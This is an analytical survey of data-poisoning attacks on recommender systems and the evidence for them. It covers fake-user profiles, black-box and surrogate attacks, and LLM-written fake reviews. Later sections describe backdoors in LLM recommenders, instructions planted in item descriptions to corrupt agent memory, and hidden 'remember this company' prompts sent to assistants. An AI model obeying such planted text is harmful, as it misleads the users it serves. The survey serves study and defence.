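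The type of data also mattered more than the attack method. With the graph-based system, average profiles promoted unpopular Amazon videos to 3.2% of users, more than half the share the optimised attack reached. On the MovieLens data, the same simple profiles had no effect and the optimised attack had little. The Amazon data contained ratings for only 0.09% of possible user-video pairs, compared with 6.3% for MovieLens. Fang and colleagues suspect that fake users who resemble many real ones are easier to create in sparse data.

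### Which items are easiest to promote

Items with few ratings are generally the easiest to promote. In Lam and Riedl's tests of the user-based method, a film's existing number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in how much the attack increased its appearances in users' top 40. The item-based method showed no such pattern.

In the equation for matrix factorisation, an item's number is its average rating if every user's number is 1 and $\lambda$ is negligible. Ten fake ratings of 5 would then raise an average of 3 to 4.3 for an item with five existing ratings, but only to 3.04 for an item with 500.

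Huang and colleagues suggest that obscure items are also easier to promote because they have few similar items to compete with. When an attack promotes an item, similar items tend to rise with it and compete for the same places. Every user sees K items, so the hit ratios of all items always add up to K (the paper gives the total as 1). This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the simpler one that an obscure item has few real ratings to outweigh the fake ones.

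Unpopular items gain most in relative terms because they start from almost nothing, but they don't always end up with the largest audience. In the graph-based system, fake users equal to 3% of real ones multiplied the hit ratio of unpopular Amazon videos by about 1,700 and that of randomly chosen videos by 96. The unpopular videos then reached 17.3% of users and the random ones 18.3%. The two groups were also more alike than they might seem, since the average video in the data had only 4.5 ratings.

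New items are attractive targets because they have few ratings just when sellers most want to promote them. Lam and Riedl began their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were targeting new films in this way. They looked hard for signs of it in their own data and found none.

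## How much can an attacker do without seeing inside the recommender?

Most of the optimised recommender attacks described so far assume the attacker knows every real rating, and often the algorithm too. An outsider attacking a large shop or video site usually knows neither. In published black-box attacks, attackers make up for this in three main ways. They develop the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it also working on the real one, learn from the recommendations the site shows, or use outside information, such as user histories from another site.

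### Practising on a surrogate model

An attacker can train their own recommender, find fake users that manipulate it, and then create the same fake users on the real site. This works if the two recommenders learn similar things from similar data. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) tests how well such attacks transfer from one recommender to another and identifies an error in earlier methods for choosing the fake ratings.

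To improve a fake rating, the attacker needs to know how a small change in it would affect the attacker's measure of success, $L_{\text{adv}}$. If $\hat X$ is the fake data and $\theta^*$ the weights after training, the full answer is

$$\nabla_{\hat X} L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

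The first term gives the effect of the fake data if the trained weights stay fixed, and the second gives its effect on the weights. According to Tang and colleagues, four earlier attacks, including the 2016 attack on matrix factorisation by Li and colleagues, left out the second term.

Suppose Dev's number is 1 and a film's number is 3, so the predicted rating is 1 × 3 = 3. A fake rating raises the film's number by 0.1. It also changes other films' numbers, which raises Dev's number by 0.05 when the model is refitted. A calculation that holds Dev's number fixed gives a rise of 0.1 in the predicted rating, but the true rise is about 0.25.

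Tang and colleagues recovered the missing term by treating the surrogate's whole training run as one long formula. Each training step depends on the fake data and on the weights from the step before, so the effect of a fake rating can be traced back through all $L$ steps and added up:

$$\nabla_{\hat X} L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^{(l)}}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^{(l)}}{\partial \hat X}$$

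The exact calculation requires storing the weights from every training step, which is impractical for a large model. Tracing only the last few steps reduces the storage needed. On a small artificial dataset with 900 real users and 100 fake ones, the attack put the target item in the top ten for 56.8% of users with the exact calculation and 36.8% when it traced only the last 5% of the steps. In this test, the victim used the same kind of model as the surrogate.

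The transfer test used real data from Gowalla, a service on which people recorded the places they visited. The attacker knew the data but not the victim's algorithm. Tang and colleagues designed 131 fake users, 1% of the number of real ones, using a matrix factorisation model as the surrogate and tracing the last 10% of its training steps. They then trained six recommenders on the poisoned data. The table shows how many users had at least one of five target venues in their top 50 recommendations. "Popular" venues are the top 5% by number of visits, and "obscure" ones are the bottom half.

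| Victim | Popular, before | Popular, after | Obscure, before | Obscure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Item-based autoencoder | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Metric learning | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Item-based neighbourhood | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.7% | 1.9% |

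The attack worked on all six recommenders, but its effect varied widely. With the neighbourhood method, the fake users put popular targets in front of about 1,380 more real users. With neural collaborative filtering, they put them in front of only about 100 more, which is fewer than the number of fake accounts.

Tang and colleagues conclude that obscure items are harder to promote. This is mostly true in percentage points, except for neural collaborative filtering, but the obscure venues gained far more in relative terms. The researchers had removed every venue with fewer than 15 visits, so the test didn't cover new items.

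The missing term's effect on transfer is less clear. When the surrogate was a matrix factorisation model, the attack that included the term transferred much better in most cases than the one that left it out. But the two versions also trained the surrogate by different methods, which may explain part of the gap. When the surrogate was an autoencoder (a network that compresses each item's record and then rebuilds it), including the term generally didn't improve transfer. A more exact calculation fits the attack more closely to the surrogate, which doesn't necessarily help against a different model.

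### Copying a recommender through its own output

An attacker needs data to train a surrogate, but clicks and views are usually private. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) showed that the attacker can generate substitute data from the recommender itself. A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from their earlier choices, much as a language model predicts the next word. An attacker who starts with a random item and repeatedly picks from the recommendations that follow can therefore produce a sequence that resembles a real user's history.

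Yue and colleagues collected many such histories, along with the ranked list of up to 100 items that the recommender returned at each step. They then trained a copy to reproduce the lists. The training penalised the copy for putting neighbouring items in the wrong order, and for scoring a random item above a listed one. Histories of random items produced worse copies because they lacked the patterns in real behaviour.

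An attacker could design fake users on a copy of the recommender, then use them to manipulate the original. In the basic setting, the attacker knew the type of model but not its weights or training data. Yue and colleagues also tried copies that used a different type of model from the original.

The attack assumes that the recommender will return a list for any history the attacker submits. Most shops and video sites recommend items to accounts, so an attacker would have to build each history by clicking through its items. The study's query limit also counts a whole history as one query, but the recommender returns a new list at every step, so a history of 50 items would need about 50 lists.

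In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) also built a surrogate without the site's past interaction data. It estimates which items the hidden recommender treats as similar, and they report that attacks developed on the surrogate also worked against several kinds of collaborative filtering.

### Learning from the site's recommendations

An attacker can also skip the surrogate and learn by trial and error on the real system. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The program chooses which items fake users click, and its reward depends on how often the system then recommends the target item. It needs no knowledge of the recommendation algorithm. Song and colleagues report good results across eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets.

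Trial and error can take many attempts. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, lists inefficient use of data and unstable learning as weaknesses of these attacks. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) trains its attack on a simulated recommender instead of the live site. However, Yue and colleagues point out that this attack assumes access to all the victim's interaction data, so the attacker needs fewer attempts on the live site but more knowledge at the start.

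### Borrowing real histories and public facts

In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020) copied real users' histories from one film site to another. Their attack, CopyAttack, considers only people who rated the target film on the source site. It learns from feedback which of them to copy and how much of each history to keep.

Copying 30 histories from Flixster to MovieLens raised the target films' top-20 hit ratio from 3.8% to 26.0%. With histories from Netflix, it rose from 4.6% to 27.0%. Copying histories at random had almost no effect. Randomly choosing people who had rated the target and trimming their histories to a fixed share gave at best 17.7% with Flixster and 10.2% with Netflix. A version that learned which histories to copy but didn't trim them reached 8.6% with Flixster and 6.6% with Netflix, so the attack depended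 on trimming as well as selection.

Fan and colleagues argue that copied histories are hard to detect because they are real, but didn't run a detector on the copied accounts. The histories copied from Flixster were unusually long, averaging 695 films, compared with about 23 for the MovieLens users in the test. The target films were all obscure, and people who have rated an obscure film have usually rated many others.

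*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presents KGAttack, which uses public facts from a knowledge graph. This is a database that links items through shared features, such as a film's director or actors. To promote the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, for example, fake users might also watch the first. The attack uses the graph to narrow the choice of items and reinforcement learning to pick among them.

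The table shows the target items' hit ratios in top-20 lists with 75 fake users. In the "random" column, each fake user chose the target item and a random set of other items.

| Data | No attack | Random | PoisonRec | KGAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0% | 46.4% | 61.0% | 67.2% |
| Book-Crossing | 19.1% | 70.6% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Last.fm | 19.3% | 24.2% | 44.2% | 45.2% |

Feedback helped a lot, since PoisonRec beat the random profiles by 15 to 22 percentage points. The knowledge graph added about 6 points on MovieLens and 1 point or less on the other two datasets.

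These hit ratios are much higher than those for most attacks in the previous section, but both studies used an easier test, ranking the target against about 100 randomly chosen items instead of the whole catalogue. An item placed at random would make the top 20 about 20% of the time, so CopyAttack's 26% and 27% are only slightly better than chance. In Fan and colleagues' first test, which had 6,984 films, a film ranked 1,000th overall would make the top 20 of a 100-film sample about nine times in ten, but no real user would see it.

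The short lists also made learning easier. Chen and colleagues rewarded their program whenever the target item reached the top 20 of one of these sampled lists, so the program could get feedback on its progress long before the item would appear in a real user's list.

Fan and colleagues also never retrained the recommender during the attack. The recommender describes each item using the accounts currently linked to it, so new accounts took effect immediately. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of system for the results in the table, and they classify this kind of attack as evasion, not poisoning. They also attacked two recommenders that they retrained on the poisoned data, and KGAttack beat nearly all the alternatives on those.

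### Promoting an item through another one

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to use far fewer fake accounts. Suppose a seller wants to promote an obscure gardening book to people who read crime novels. The seller finds a book that is easier to promote to those readers, such as a crime novel, and creates fake users who have chosen both. The recommender learns to associate the two books, so when the novel rises in the recommendations, the gardening book tends to rise too.

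The attacker chooses the other item by testing candidates on a surrogate, then adjusts the fake users to promote both items. Using data on half of the users, the attacker minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{linked}}$$

where each loss falls as the system recommends that item more, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The balance made little difference. In one test, values from 0.1 to 0.9 all gave hit ratios between 0.95% and 1.04%.

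On Amazon book data, ten fake users raised the target's hit ratio in top-20 lists from 0 to 1.14% among a group of readers with similar tastes, and five raised it to 0.38%. The attack by Tang and colleagues did not raise it with either five or ten fake users.

These effects are tiny in absolute terms. Every hit ratio in this test is a multiple of 1 in 1,050, which suggests that the group had about 1,050 readers. If so, the ten fake accounts reached 12 of them. In a similar test, the target book still ranked about 19,670th out of 20,679 on average after the attack.

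The comparison with the older attack also varies within the study. For randomly chosen readers, Tang and colleagues' attack has a hit ratio of 0 in one table and IndirectAD has 0.40%. In another table, apparently for the same conditions, the figures are 0.31% and 0.74%, so IndirectAD's hit ratio is only about 2.4 times as high. On MovieLens, most of the gains were below 0.5 percentage points, while two clean runs of one recommender differed by 0.6 points.

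Mao and colleagues also tested whether the fake users were easy to detect, using AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake user a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. An existing detector scored at most 0.22, so it usually rated fake users as less suspicious than real ones. The researchers count this as a failure to detect the attack, but a defender who noticed the pattern could reverse the scores and get an AUC of at least 0.78.

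A simple detector based on unusual pairs of items scored 0.72 when every fake user had chosen both linked items. When only 30% of the fake users had chosen both, the detector scored 0.61, but the attack's hit ratio fell from 0.74% to 0.40%.

### Fake users written by language models

Language models can simulate how a plausible customer behaves, which earlier attacks had to learn from private data. The attack in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from public details of the target item, such as its title and category. A language model invents people who might like the item, checks that their tastes fit it, and selects a varied group. Each simulated person then rates other items and writes reviews, with a record of earlier choices to keep the behaviour consistent.

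The reviews matter because some recommenders learn from text as well as ratings. A recommender that ignores text would be affected only by the ratings. The simulated users mention features of the target item in reviews of unrelated items, which spreads the association beyond the target's own page. Gu and colleagues report that the attack beat earlier low-knowledge attacks on recommenders with and without reviews, and that the fake users were hard to find with detection algorithms.

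Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, combine generated reviews with the surrogate approach. Their own earlier attack had used GPT-2, whose reviews were often repetitive, illogical or factually wrong. The new one gives a more capable model suitable examples and adjusts the style of its reviews. It tests the resulting fake users on a surrogate recommender and on a detector, then improves them against the combined measure

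$$\lambda L_{\text{transfer}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{detection}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to promoting the item and how much to avoiding detection. The attacker has only part of the victim's data. Yang and colleagues report that the attack beat earlier methods on both counts. Because the attacker trains the detector too, a real site's detector could still catch signs that the attacker's version misses, such as many accounts registered from the same device.

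Both attacks make fake reviews cheap to write, but the attacker still has to pay for accounts and, on sites that accept reviews only from buyers, for the products.

### How realistic are the experiments?

Attackers who don't know the algorithm often still know a lot about the users. Yang and colleagues compared 13 earlier attacks and classed ten as needing all of the victim's rating data. This overstates what two of the ten require, since random and bandwagon profiles need only averages and a rough idea of what is popular. That still leaves eight of the 13 attacks needing all of the data.

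Full access is more unrealistic on some sites than on others. Tang and colleagues note that Amazon's ratings and reviews are public, so an attacker could collect many of them. Clicks, viewing times and purchases without reviews are much harder to obtain.

The public datasets used in these experiments are also old, so an attacker who relies on them may be working with outdated tastes. Mao and colleagues tried to test this by designing their attack on half of a dataset and training the victim on all of it. Because they split the data by user rather than by date, their result shows that the attack can tolerate missing users, but leaves untested whether it would still work after several years of new products and changing fashions.

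Experiments can also understate how many accounts an attack needs. CopyAttack's limit of 30 fake users did not count the 50 other accounts that the attacker used to watch the recommendations. KGAttack also used 50 such accounts, which the researchers drew from the real users in the data. An outsider would have to create such accounts and give each a believable history.

It is unclear how these numbers would grow on a large site. Mao and colleagues calculate that 1% of a million users is 10,000 accounts, while 0.05% is 500. But their experiments used one to 15 fake users, on datasets with at most about 32,000 real ones. They didn't test whether 500 accounts would have a similar effect among a million users, or whether the number needed depends more on how many ratings the target and its rivals already have.

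Attacks that learn from feedback can also take too long. Anyone with an account can look at a site's recommendations, so Gu and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that regular feedback is rarely available in practice, but the feedback may be slow. CopyAttack checked the results after every three new users, or ten times in all, and KGAttack checked 25 times. If a site retrained its recommender once a day, 25 rounds would take 25 days. Real customers would also be changing the recommendations during that time, so the attacker couldn't be sure which changes the fake users had caused.

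None of these experiments included a defender who could respond during the attack. At most, the researchers ran a detector on the finished fake users. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform could also limit registrations, look for bots, and check whether an account's activity over time makes sense. Removing accounts partway through would especially hurt an attack that learns from feedback, because the attacker would lose both the fake users and the information about what had worked.

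## Do recommenders built on language models, or trained on users' devices, change the risk?

The recommenders described so far mostly learn from a table of users and items that the site keeps. Some newer designs generate a code for the next item, read item descriptions, or keep written notes about each user, while others leave the data on users' phones. Attackers still have to interfere with training in some of these designs, but in others they only need to change text that a language model reads while picking recommendations.

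Researchers who attacked these designs generally didn't attack an older recommender under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether the newer designs are more vulnerable overall.

### Generative recommenders

Like the sequential recommenders described earlier, a generative recommender predicts a user's next item from their past choices. It gives each item a short code based on its features, so similar items tend to share symbols. In one test, the codes for a digital caliper and a digital angle gauge began with the same symbol. The model takes a user's history as a string of codes and generates the next item's code one symbol at a time, as a language model generates text. It tracks several likely codes as it does this, then converts the best ones back into items.

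*AlignPoison* describes an attack that adds fake user histories to the training data of such a system. The attack promotes a target item only to users who have just chosen a particular popular item, such as a caliper. The popular item works like the trigger in a language-model backdoor, but ordinary shoppers supply it through their own choices.

The simplest fake histories, random items followed by the target, had almost no effect. Putting the trigger just before the target made them much more effective. In the full attack, the attacker also queries the recommender to choose the items that come before the trigger, favoring those that the system recommends often and already tends to follow with the trigger.

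The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the target's top-ten hit ratio among users who had just chosen the trigger. The headings give the percentage of training histories that were fake.

| Data | Random items, no trigger (1%) | Random items and trigger (1%) | Full attack (1%) | Random items and trigger (0.5%) | Full attack (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial supplies | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
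| Office products | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Short videos | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |

Most of the effect on the two shopping datasets came from the trigger. Choosing the other items carefully helped more at lower poisoning rates, and barely helped on office products at a rate of 1%.

These figures look much higher than most hit ratios for older recommenders, but they cover only users who had just chosen the trigger. If 2% of a site's users had done so, a rise of 36.7 points would affect about 0.7% of all users. The researchers say it is unclear whether generative recommenders inherit, reduce or amplify the risks of older designs.

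The attack also needs a recommender that returns a list for any history the attacker submits. An established detector for fake accounts did about as well as random guessing. When it was set to flag 1% of real users by mistake, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones.

Other recommenders give a language model the items' titles instead of codes. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in these systems by adding triggers to item titles in the training set. Sellers usually write these titles themselves.

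### Recommenders that look up item descriptions

A retrieval-based recommender turns each item's description into an embedding. It represents a user by a weighted average of the embeddings of items they have chosen, then retrieves the items closest to that average. A language model then ranks the retrieved items using their descriptions.

A seller who edits a description can therefore affect both steps without creating fake accounts, changing the interaction data or waiting for the model to be retrained. The system only has to recompute the embedding of the edited text.

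Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, tested this on MovieLens data with 365 users and 3,079 films. They changed only the films' tags, trying to promote rare films and demote popular ones. To demote a popular film, for instance, they looked for tags that were more common on rare films but still suited this one. The score of tag $t$ for film $i$ was

$$\log\frac{P(t \mid \text{rare films})}{P(t \mid \text{popular films})} \times \cos(e_t, e_i)$$

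where $e_t$ and $e_i$ are the embeddings of the tag and the film. (The published formula also has a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A tag that is three times as common on rare films and has a similarity of 0.8 to the film scores $1.10 \times 0.8 = 0.88$.

Changing one tag per film lowered the hit ratio of popular films at the retrieval step from 32.3% to 30.2%, and changing five lowered it to 28.1%. The attack failed to promote rare films, whose hit ratio fell from 9.1% to 4.5%. Using the same pool of tags for every film instead raised the hit ratio of popular films, to as much as 43.8%.

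Nazary and colleagues conclude that popular items are easier to manipulate than rare ones. Fake ratings, by contrast, usually work best on items with few real ratings to outweigh them. In a text-based system, an item's embedding doesn't depend on how many people rated it, so having many real ratings doesn't protect a popular item.

But the researchers tried only to demote popular films and only to promote rare ones, so the result might mean that demotion is easier than promotion. The numbers are also small. The percentages fit 192 test cases for popular films and 66 for rare ones, which would mean that after one tag, hits fell from 62 to 58 for popular films and from six to three for rare ones.

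About 70% of the films had no tags, so the researchers also had GPT-3.5 write descriptions and took new tags from them. They present this as a partial defence, but in their results table, changing one tag in the enriched data cut the hit ratio of popular films from 37.5% to 19.8%, a much bigger drop than in the original data. In their discussion, however, they report the smaller drop for the enriched data. If the table is right, the extra text made popular films easier to demote.

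In a follow-up, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite about 10% of each film's description, for example by adding emotional words or borrowing phrases from other films. They compared two versions of the recommender, one based on OpenAI's models and the other on Sentence Transformers, an open-source embedding tool. In the OpenAI version, rare films moved up in eight of nine comparisons, including one where their average position improved from 7.0 to 4.7. In the Sentence Transformers version, they moved down in eight of nine.

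The paper reports that the rewrites also demoted popular films, but its figures show popular films moving up in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two studies are good evidence that small edits to text can change rankings, but much weaker evidence that a seller can control whether an item moves up or down.

### Federated recommenders

A federated recommender leaves clicks and ratings on users' devices. The server sends each device the shared part of the model, including a vector for every item. The device trains on its user's history, keeps the user's vector private, and sends back only its proposed changes to the shared part. The server combines the changes from many devices and starts another round.

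Keeping histories on users' devices protects privacy, but it also means the server can't inspect them for fake ratings. An attacker who controls a phone doesn't need a fake history, because they can send the server any changes to the model they like. This attack, which involves no text, alters training without altering a stored dataset, so it is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning in the strict sense.

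Suppose 99 phones send updates that leave an obscure game's number unchanged, and one malicious phone sends an update that would raise it by 5. Averaging the 100 updates raises the number by 0.05, so 20 such rounds raise it by 1.

In *Spattack*, Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used such false updates to promote items to one group of users. The attacker defines the group by items that all its members have chosen. An attacker selling health supplements to older people might pick medications and walking sticks. The attack builds imitation user vectors for the group and for everyone else, then sends updates that pull the target item's vector towards the group's vectors and push it away from the others.

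The table shows the share of users who saw the target item.

| Data | Malicious users | Target group, top 5 | Other users, top 5 | Other users, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam games | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

The attack needed only about two accounts on the smaller MovieLens dataset and six on the larger one. But it was less selective than the percentages suggest, because the target groups were tiny. The percentages for the smaller MovieLens dataset fit a target group of seven people. If that is the group's size, the attack put the item in the top five for those seven and for 59 others. On Steam, it seems to have reached 61 people in the target group and about 230 outside it.

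Two earlier, less precise attacks put the item in every user's top five on the larger MovieLens dataset, with the same 0.1% of malicious users. In the tests of ordinary matrix factorisation described above, attacks with 0.5% fake users reached at most 23% of real users. The datasets and models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison. But federated systems may plausibly be easier targets, because malicious phones receive the current shared model in every round and the attacker can adjust the phones' updates to it.

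Yan and colleagues also tested seven defences. One used the median of the phones' requests instead of the average, and it stopped the attack completely on both MovieLens datasets. In the example above, the median request is 0, so the malicious phone has no effect. But this defence stopped working when at least 1% of users were malicious, and it made ordinary recommendations worse because it also ignores most honest requests.

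### Recommenders that keep a memory

Agentic recommenders use a language model that keeps written notes about each user and, in some systems, each item. The model rewrites the notes after new interactions and rereads them before making a recommendation, so a false note can affect many later recommendations without any change to the model's weights or training data.

A seller may be able to corrupt these notes through an item's description. In *Get the Agents Drunk*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined appealing text with instructions that stopped the system from updating its notes about the item, so the seller's version stayed in place. They tested this on Amazon product data, with GPT-3.5 ranking one target item against nine random ones.

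For CDs, the target's chance of coming first rose from 5% to 40% in the basic system. It rose to 31% in a version that retrieved relevant notes and to 49% in one that used the order of past choices. For office products and musical instruments, it rose to between 13% and 24%. The target competed with few other items, as in some earlier tests, and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

False notes can also spread between agents. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a recommender in which language-model agents represented 100 users and 50 to 200 films. They compromised a quarter of the agents and planted odd but recognisable ideas, such as an obscure theatrical genre. They then counted how many other agents picked up these ideas in their notes.

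The false notes spread quickly at first and then levelled off. In the standard set-up, they reached about 32% of the clean user agents and 63% of the clean film agents. A possible explanation for the levelling off is that agents also lose planted ideas when they rewrite their notes. For example, if 10% of clean agents pick up the idea each round and 20% of contaminated ones lose it, the contaminated share settles at a third.

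Rewriting corrected altered words and spellings but kept planted ideas, because a summary preserves meaning. Systems built on newer language models were harder to contaminate, which Hu and colleagues attribute partly to the models' better knowledge of the world. A detector trained to recognise compromised agents cut contamination to 6% for users but only to 47% for films.

An attacker would rarely control a quarter of all agents, and an outsider normally can't replace the agents' basic instructions, as some of these attacks did. The main measure was what the notes contained rather than what the system then recommended.

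An assistant's memory can also hold photographs. In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) altered photographs in ways that people would struggle to see but that moved their embeddings towards a chosen product. A simulated shopping assistant stored the photographs and retrieved them when a later request seemed related. Its advice then matched the attacker's goal in 85% of cases. A defence that cleaned each image and checked how much each memory affected the advice reduced this to about 10%. Recording where images came from barely helped, because the altered photographs arrived through normal uploads. The attacker still has to get a photograph into the assistant's memory, for example by sharing it on a platform where the victim might save it.

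Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied a language-model agent that browses a social feed and likes posts on its owner's behalf. The simulated feed scored each post by

$$\text{similarity to the user's profile} \times (1 + \text{average similarity to recent likes})$$

Suppose an ordinary post has a profile similarity of 0.8 and an off-topic post has 0.7. If their similarities to the agent's recent likes are 0.8 and 0.5, the ordinary post ranks higher, scoring 0.8 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.44 against 0.7 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.05. The attacker plants a series of posts that move gradually from the user's interests towards the off-topic post. Once the agent has liked several of these, the similarity to recent likes might be 0.5 for the ordinary post and 0.95 for the off-topic one. The off-topic post then ranks higher, at 1.37 to 1.20.

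The drift is limited because exactly matching the recent likes can at most double a post's score. If ordinary posts need a profile similarity of 0.8 to enter the feed, a planted post still needs at least about 0.59, according to the theory in *The Like Trap*.

In the simulation, the planted posts changed the agent's likes, and the likes changed the feed, without any model being retrained. On a real site, those likes could also become training data, so text aimed at one agent might poison the recommender for other people. The test conditions favored the attacker, who knew the user's biography and planted 200 posts among 2,000 genuine ones.

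General-purpose agents also have this weakness. Every combination of agent software and language model tested in *MemSecBench* (2026) was susceptible to memory attacks.

Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in the memory of ordinary AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in industries including health and finance. The companies hid instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page, so anyone who clicked one also told their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

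All were real businesses promoting themselves, and some used free tools made for the purpose. Microsoft found that the success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases. It didn't report how many assistants had stored the instructions or how often their later recommendations changed.

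## Is interaction data manipulated on real platforms?

Fake reviews and fake plays on real platforms are well documented, and people have paid fines and gone to prison for them. There is much less evidence that these fakes have changed what a recommender learns. Most of this fraud is meant to change a number that shoppers see or that triggers a payment, and outsiders can rarely examine the data behind a recommendation.

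### Fake visits on five live websites

The most direct evidence comes from Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, who tested an attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which depend on how often visitors open the same two pages in one session. Google had published the formula that YouTube used to compare two videos:

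$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people watched both videos in one session, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the videos' total views. Dividing by total views stops hits from appearing on every list, but it also makes obscure videos easier to promote. Suppose Video B has 2,000 views and shares 100 of them with Video A. For A's list, what matters is the ratio 100/2,000, or 0.05. A video with 500 views and no connection to A would overtake B after 27 fake joint visits, since 27/527 is 0.051. (YouTube excluded videos with very few views.)

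On each site, Yang and colleagues picked 40 items at random and spent three weeks trying to promote half of them and demote the rest. On YouTube, each promoted video ended up on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average. Those other videos had more than 600,000 past views in total, which is not a count of the people who saw the promoted video. The attack worked on more than half of the lists it targeted.

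The attack had less reach on other platforms. Promoted restaurants on Yelp appeared on the lists of more than 20 other restaurants, and promoted LinkedIn profiles gained about 15 appearances. A smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its hidden view counts. Amazon showed lists based on views only for products with few recent sales, and otherwise used lists based on purchases. The researchers didn't attack the purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products.

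The researchers knew of no way to run the test without affecting the real sites. To limit the harm, they kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and tested the attacks on YouTube's personal recommendations against 25 accounts of their own. Their discussion of risks covers the sites and their users but not the owners of demoted items, such as the restaurants on Yelp.

These results describe the sites as they were about ten years ago. Google researchers had by then published a deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would affect it.

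### The market for fake reviews

Fake reviews are easier to study than fake visits because sellers advertise for them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds to people who bought a product and gave it five stars. It found about 23 of these groups on an average day in 2020, with around 16,000 members each. Over nine months, research assistants picked posts roughly at random and traced them to about 1,500 products. The team then tracked those products' reviews and sales.

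Few of the sellers were seeking first reviews for a new product. The median product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, slightly above the 4.2 of competing products, although earlier fake reviews may have raised it.

A seller can recover the cost of buying a review with a few extra sales. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, the seller loses the $15 plus about $4.40 in sales tax, payment fees and Amazon's commission, or about $19.40 per review. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews therefore suit products that are cheap to make. Demoting a rival this way costs more, because the attacker has to pay the rival's full price.

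After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The higher ratings lasted only two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, but many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the fake reviews may not have caused the whole increase.

Better evidence of cause comes from mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around then, and their products gained few or no extra reviews. He et al. compared these products with similar ones whose sellers had recruited at other times. Sales rank, where 1 is the best seller, worsened by 22% for the 74 products and improved by 16% for the comparison products.

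On these figures, a product ranked 10,000th would have slipped to about 12,200th without fake reviews and climbed to about 8,400th with them. The second number is 31% lower than the first, though the paper calls this a 45.5% reduction, which is actually how much higher the first number is than the second. The purge came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which also changed what people bought. But the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with false purge dates four weeks earlier and later, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain it.

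Sales fell once the recruiting stopped. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of the study, reports that the average rating of new reviews fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars over the next eight weeks. Some of this drop was inevitable, since the fake five-star reviews had stopped arriving. But ratings ended up lower than when recruiting began, which suggests that many buyers felt misled. The products' Amazon search rankings improved during the campaigns and had fallen only slightly two months after they ended.

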